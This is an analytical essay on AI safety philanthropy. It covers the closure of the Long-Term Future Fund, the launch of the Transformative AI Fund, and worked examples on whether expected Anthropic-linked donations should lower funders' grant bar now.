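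The commenter's question from May is harder to answer by pointing only to grantmakers' limited time. He named five well-known organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators assessed such groups within a month or two. In the example, expanding a trusted organisation gives the greatest gain per hour, so a busy grantmaker should fund that first. If Coefficient Giving hadn't given these organisations more, the more likely reasons are that the extra work fell below its bar or that it had assessed them recently. It had funded almost all of them before.

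### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, which are harder to justify when grantmakers' time is scarce. Its managers decided to close it in August 2026, while interest in such funding was growing. Parikh, who led the fund, explained that there had been few other AI safety funders when it started, but several now ran large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy. He and his colleagues also had other work they considered more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

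The fund was legally part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which made the work harder because many of the grants that most excited Parikh were legally complicated for the centre or risky for its reputation. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy advocacy. They took a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he was beginning to adjust which grants he would consider to suit the centre. In the formula, these grants had a high h, whatever their size.

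Parikh nevertheless doubts that "evaluator hours" are the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the AI safety community more urgently needs to get better at noticing and acting on important ideas that others underrate. In his view, full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they rarely know any area deeply enough to back a promising but low-status idea.

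This is a problem for any plan that relies on hiring, because ten more grantmakers with the same contacts and opinions might compete to fund the same organisations. But the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time experts kept applicants waiting for months in 2023, and a fund can't support an unusual idea if nobody has read the application. Parikh accepts that full-time staff are very useful for working through small grants. His argument is strongest for large sums, where misjudging a whole line of research does far more harm than a slow reply.

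The fund had about $3.7 million left. EA Funds planned to spend about $2.8 million of it on existing applicants and longtermist projects, partly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, with the fund's managers making the final decisions. The other $0.9 million, approximately, would go to a new AI fund. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the contribution. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the more serious conflict of interest remained, since managers in such a small field would often fund friends and former colleagues.

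One reason for the plan was that the managers wouldn't have to lower their bar significantly to use up the money. A fund that has to spend everything by a fixed date will accept weaker and weaker projects as the date approaches, because any money left over is useless to it. If its last $1 million can only reduce risk at $500 million per basis point, but another fund can use the money next year at $200 million per basis point, passing it on does two and a half times as much good.

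### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a narrower remit. Most of its money will go to technical AI safety, AI governance and supporting work such as training and forecasting. It will fund biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI. A few grants may go to other questions, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. Parikh didn't want to hand over the old name because he thought the old fund's record mostly reflected its managers' judgement, and the new team would have to demonstrate its own.

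Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads the new fund full-time, and Parikh advises it. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists the usual grant range as $10,000 to $150,000. Grants will rarely exceed $300,000, and the team doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. Anyone can apply at any time.

The new team believes organisations are scarcer than money or people. The field has plenty of courses and fellowships to train researchers, but much less help for people who want to start organisations that could employ them. Founders are hard to find, though the team thinks more people would try to start organisations if the alternative to a safe job weren't months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens, but many large funders don't make grants that small. The team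 expects most of its grants to achieve little and relies on a few very successful ones to justify the rest.

Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff is closely related to this shortage of founders, because its grantmakers spend many of their hours looking for founders. The two funders could still reach opposite decisions about the same applicant. The Transformative AI Fund began with about $1 million, enough for 20 grants of $50,000. At 20 hours each, assessing the 20 successful applications would take 400 hours, well within a year's work for one person. Rejected applications take time too, but the fund is still likely to run out of money before staff time. Coefficient Giving could reject a $50,000 project that is twice as good as the bar because it isn't worth 20 hours of a grantmaker's time, while the smaller fund could reject it because the $1 million has already been spent.

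A large funder can solve part of this problem by giving the small fund a lump sum. Suppose Coefficient Giving spent 100 hours assessing the Transformative AI Fund and gave it $5 million for 100 grants of $50,000. At $10,000 an hour, the large funder's time would add $1 million to the cost, so the grants would need to do 1.2 times as much good per dollar as its bar requires, down from 5 times if its own staff assessed each one. The smaller fund would still need enough people to make good choices. The Transformative AI Fund was hiring an associate to spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking, and it promised to publish its first quarterly report, including response times and other measures of its work, before the end of 2026.

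## Whether money expected later should lower the bar now

The Transformative AI Fund's managers want AI safety funders to spend much more before the new AI donors arrive. If they are right, the bar is too high, and funders are turning down some projects they should fund. But if the donors never arrive, funders who followed this advice will have spent their reserves on weak projects and will have to refuse better ones later.

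### The value of a saved dollar

A funder should keep spending until a dollar does as much good now as it would be expected to do if invested and spent later. That amount of good per dollar is the right bar for today. Spending more now brings the two values closer together, because each extra dollar goes to a slightly weaker grant and leaves less for the future, so later grants have to be slightly better to get funded.

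Suppose a dollar grows to G dollars by the later date, and new donors have arrived by then with probability p. The bar for today is

value now = G × [p × value later with new donors + (1 − p) × value later without them]

The fund in the five-grant example could invest its money for two years at 5% a year after inflation, which makes G about 1.10. If new donors arrive, the weakest project it funds in two years will be like E, at $500 million per basis point, or 0.002 basis points per $1 million. If they don't, the weakest project will be like C, at $100 million per basis point, or 0.01 basis points per $1 million. The table shows the bar for different probabilities that new donors arrive.

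| Chance of new donors | Basis points from $1 million saved for two years | Maximum price per basis point now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0110 | $91 million |
| 30% | 0.0084 | $119 million |
| 60% | 0.0057 | $174 million |
| 90% | 0.0031 | $324 million |
| 100% | 0.0022 | $454 million |

Expected money lowers the bar, but by less than a funder might guess. A 60% chance of new donors almost doubles the maximum price, but grant D, at $200 million, would qualify only if the chance were about 68%. Saved money does five times as much good if the donors don't come, so even a small chance of that is a strong reason to save. A funder who averaged the two later prices would get $340 million at a 60% chance and spend far too freely.

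The result also depends on how the funder invests. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI companies prosper and new donors appear, in which case the funder's investments double, and that otherwise they halve. The average return is 40%, compared with 10% from the safer investment. But most of the gain comes when funding is already plentiful, so a saved $1 million is worth only 0.0044 basis points, and the maximum price rises to $227 million.

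Much of the expected AI money has this pattern. According to Canelakes, Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to its Public Benefit Fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, so the next addition would come at a share price of about $124.50. The shares swung by more than $30 in their first three days of trading. A funder that holds similar shares has less reason to save than its average return suggests, or a good reason to switch to other investments.

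### Short timelines and early risk

If transformative AI arrives before the funder spends its savings, the money may be useless for AI safety. In the example, a 30% chance of this would reduce the value of saving by 30% and raise the maximum price from $174 million to $249 million, which is high enough to fund D.

This assumes that early AI and new donors are independent, which is unlikely, since rapid progress would probably make AI companies more valuable and their shareholders more generous. If transformative AI arrives early only in futures where new donors also appear, the savings would have done little good in those futures, so losing them matters less and the maximum price is only $197 million. Most of the value of saving comes from futures where AI progress is slow and money is scarce, which supports Karnofsky's argument for holding some money back in case progress is slow.

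His other reason for saving, the "crunch time" before transformative AI, can reverse the effect of short timelines. If grants made in two years would do 50% more good because funders would know better what to support, the $249 million price would fall to $166 million. Short timelines can therefore raise or lower the bar, depending on whether the best opportunities are available now or just before transformative AI arrives.

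The effect of early risk depends on how quickly a grant works. If a third of the remaining AI risk falls within the next two years, money spent after that can reduce only the other two thirds. In the original example, this would raise the maximum price from $174 million to $262 million for a grant that works immediately. But a new organisation that needs two years to become useful also misses the early risk, so its maximum price stays at $174 million.

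Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines and the need to prepare for new donors as reasons to spend faster, but the two reasons favour different grants. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, an organisation that becomes useful in 2028 is too late, whereas an experienced team could start more research this month. Coefficient Giving has a separate team, started by Claire Zabel in 2025, to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams make grants suited to a range of longer timelines.

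### The case for building organisations early

The launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, bases its case for early spending on three premises. The first is that large sums are coming. It cites Ransohoff's forecast, described earlier, and her expectation that much of the early spending will aim to make the transition to advanced AI go well.

The second premise is that the field has too few organisations to use the money. Without more of them, new donors would have to overpay existing groups or fund weak projects. The third premise is that organisations take time to build and usually start with small grants. If a donor wants to give an organisation $20 million in 2029, someone needs to have given its founder a first grant years earlier.

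Ransohoff argues that the 12 to 18 months after May 2026 will largely determine whether the field becomes big enough in time. That period ends between May and November 2027. Many Anthropic employees should be able to sell most of their shares by about the start of it, and the founders by about the end.

First grants could be valuable because they can create better options for later donors. For example, a funder might spend $1 million on ten projects, one of which becomes an organisation that can use $20 million from later donors at $200 million per basis point. Without that organisation, the donors would have spent the $20 million at $500 million per basis point, so they gain 0.06 basis points (0.1 instead of 0.04). With a 60% chance that the donors appear, the expected gain is 0.036 basis points, so the first grants cost about $28 million per basis point.

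That is roughly six times as good as the $174 million bar requires. The grants would still qualify if only about one project in 60 succeeded, or if the chance of new donors fell to 16%. A funder can therefore keep its bar where it is and count an organisation's value to later donors when it estimates what a first grant achieves. Approving weaker grants in general needs a separate argument, because a conference trip or a bigger office doesn't help anyone use $20 million in 2029.

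The gain is smaller if the founder would have started anyway once the donors arrived, because the first grant then adds only a couple of years of the organisation's work. According to the launch post, new projects will keep starting small after the money arrives, so later donors could make some of these first grants themselves. Coefficient Giving responds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money received in two years.

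### The GiveWell surge

The launch post calls for AI safety funders to copy a decision Coefficient Giving made in global health. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to the programmes GiveWell recommends for 2026, and in July it added $825 million. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge and warns that the future funding on which the decision relied might not materialise.

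The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expected more money later, both from Good Ventures and from others. According to its models, global health funders probably do the most good by spreading money evenly over time, so that the best opportunities get funded every year. If later years will have plenty of money, some of it should be spent now, when saving a life is cheaper. Coefficient Giving also wanted to give charities time to grow. Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving was now more willing to follow that preference.

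With this decision, Coefficient Giving announced that it had halved its global health bar, so it now pays up to about $100 for an extra year of healthy life instead of about $50. GiveWell had already lowered its own bar in 2026, from eight times its benchmark to six. Coefficient Giving estimates that its new bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, so GiveWell's bar was still stricter. The extra money should bring the two closer together.

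GiveWell could use such a large sum because it was already growing. GiveWell (2026) reports that it committed $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and that it expected to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year. Its grants often expand programs that work, such as $6.1 million for teams that bring vaccines to children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving says that such direct delivery expands more readily than the research and advocacy it funds elsewhere. AI safety consists largely of research and advocacy, so the parallel is weak on the most important point, how fast a field can grow without its new projects getting much worse.

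AI timelines also matter in global health, but for a different reason. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make people much richer and reduce the need for aid, so it wants to give more while people are still poor. An AI safety funder is trying to make that transition safe, and may have no useful work left afterwards.

The surge had critics within global health too. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) expects the grant to do a lot of good but notes that both organisations now depend on the same volatile source of wealth. It advises donors who give millions to build other organisations that can absorb next year's money, which is close to the Transformative AI Fund's argument. The author discloses running a global health fund that could benefit from this advice. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva called the increase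 a bad decision, and another participant replied that it wouldn't take much away from the causes Dalva preferred.

### What happens if the money doesn't come

The field has already planned around a large donor whose money didn't last. When the Future Fund collapsed in 2022, people who had left jobs to work on its projects had to seek new funding when the bar was higher.

A higher bar after a collapse has some benefit, since a funder with more good projects to choose from gets more for each dollar. But the people it turns down may have given up secure jobs, and the funder can do less for them if it has already spent its reserves. In the example of the ten first grants, the successful organisation does everything its first funder hoped for and can reduce risk at $200 million per basis point. If the new donors don't appear, the bar is $100 million per basis point and the organisation has to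 close.

Money can also come too late. Reuters' *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic's prospectus would slip by a few weeks and that the company wouldn't start marketing its shares until mid-October at the earliest. By late October, the marketing had moved to November. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reported that several other companies in the sector had postponed or withdrawn their listings. A two-month delay makes little difference to a foundation but could force a new organisation with three months of cash to close.

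Anthropic's listing in November removed the doubt about whether its shares would trade, but it didn't make the founders' pledges binding or settle who will receive the money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press in a report KSL published that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier ones, because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology.

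Fast spending can fail even when the money is real. *Reflections on "third wave" philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million plan to rebuild the schools of Newark, New Jersey. The plan relied on expensive consultants, largely left residents out and failed to improve results. Some residents first heard about it on Oprah Winfrey's television show. But the essay also recommends that donors back unproven founders long before the evidence is available, and tolerate failure as venture capitalists do. It objects to large, hurried plans, and many of the Transformative AI Fund's small first grants would probably fit its advice.

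Harmful grants become a bigger problem as the bar falls. Suppose every $1 million grant has a 2% chance of setting the field back by 0.1 basis points, an expected loss of 0.002 basis points. A grant that would otherwise cost $100 million per basis point removes 0.01 basis points, and the expected loss cancels a fifth of that. A grant that would otherwise cost $400 million per basis point removes 0.0025, and the expected loss cancels four fifths of that, raising the cost to $2 billion per basis point. A funder that lowers its bar therefore needs to check for harm more carefully, which takes staff time it is already short of.

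Supporters of early spending accept that the money may not come. Coefficient Giving calls its GiveWell decision a bet, and the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off. That view is a good answer to the risk for grants that would qualify without new donors, but not for grants to organisations that are worth funding only if new donors arrive.

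A funder can reduce the damage by paying for several years at once, or by warning founders that a grant may not be renewed. Organisations can also look for more than one funder. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says in the Associated Press report that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects mid-sized donors to play an outsize role. But several donors who all hold Anthropic shares could still run short at the same time.

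### Saving for months, decades or centuries

Funders had very different saving policies before the new AI wealth appeared. The Long-Term Future Fund smoothed its spending over months but not years. After an unusually large gift, it would look for more applications and lower its bar instead of saving the money for the next year.

The fund gave three reasons in 2023. Its managers weren't experts on how longtermist spending should change over time, and they thought donors could decide this by choosing when to give. The fund also couldn't invest as aggressively as an individual or a large foundation, so money in its bank account was likely to grow more slowly. Donors had also complained in the past about funds that were slow to make grants.

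The first reason is strong for a fund that raises its money from the public. A donor who thinks AI safety grants will be better in 2028 can invest the money until then, and a fund that saved its donors' gifts would overrule those who wanted to spend now. But under the policy the fund held only a few months' reserves, so it couldn't lower its bar until the expected money arrived.

Open Philanthropy had a horizon of 20 to 50 years, so it could spend more in one year in the expectation that other donors would give in later ones. It could also suffer from a mistaken forecast, as it did when the billions it expected from the Future Fund disappeared.

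The Patient Philanthropy Fund plans over centuries. At 5% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to $2.65 in 20 years and to more than $130 in a century. A patient funder can therefore invest now, make later grants that do far less good per dollar than today's, and still do more good in total, provided that investments keep growing at that rate and there are still useful grants to make. Waiting makes sense for problems that will last for centuries, but if transformative AI arrives in the next 20 years, most of the growth will come too late to help make it safe.

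### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree partly about how much money will reach AI safety, and when. In the worked example, increasing the chance of new donors from 60% to 90% raises the maximum price from $174 million to $324 million, a larger change than any of the timeline assumptions above produces. Better evidence should arrive in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can sell or give away most of their shares. Payments from donor-advised funds to AI safety organisations will be more informative than payments into those funds. Anthropic has promised more details about how it will run the Public Benefit Fund.

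They also disagree about whether first grants produce organisations that wouldn't otherwise exist. EA Funds could check this against the Long-Term Future Fund's record of about $35 million in grants. On the assumptions in the example, that much spending would need to produce about six organisations, each able to use $20 million at $200 million per basis point. EA Funds says many organisations received their first money from the fund, but the check would require counting how many grew that large and finding out how many would have started anyway.

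The case for caution depends just as much on what would happen to young organisations if no new donors arrived. If most could find enough support at the old bar, the main risk of spending early is losing the money. If most would close, as in the example, funders should also count the harm to people who gave up other work. The Future Fund's former grantees are the best available test. A study of how many of their projects survived, and where the people went, would be more useful than another estimate of Anthropic's value.

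Timelines are harder to settle because the evidence may arrive too late to act on. A funder can still avoid relying on one date by expanding experienced teams that can use money immediately, making some first grants to new founders, and keeping a reserve in case AI progress slows and the new donors never appear. The reserve should be in investments that would hold their value if AI shares fell.
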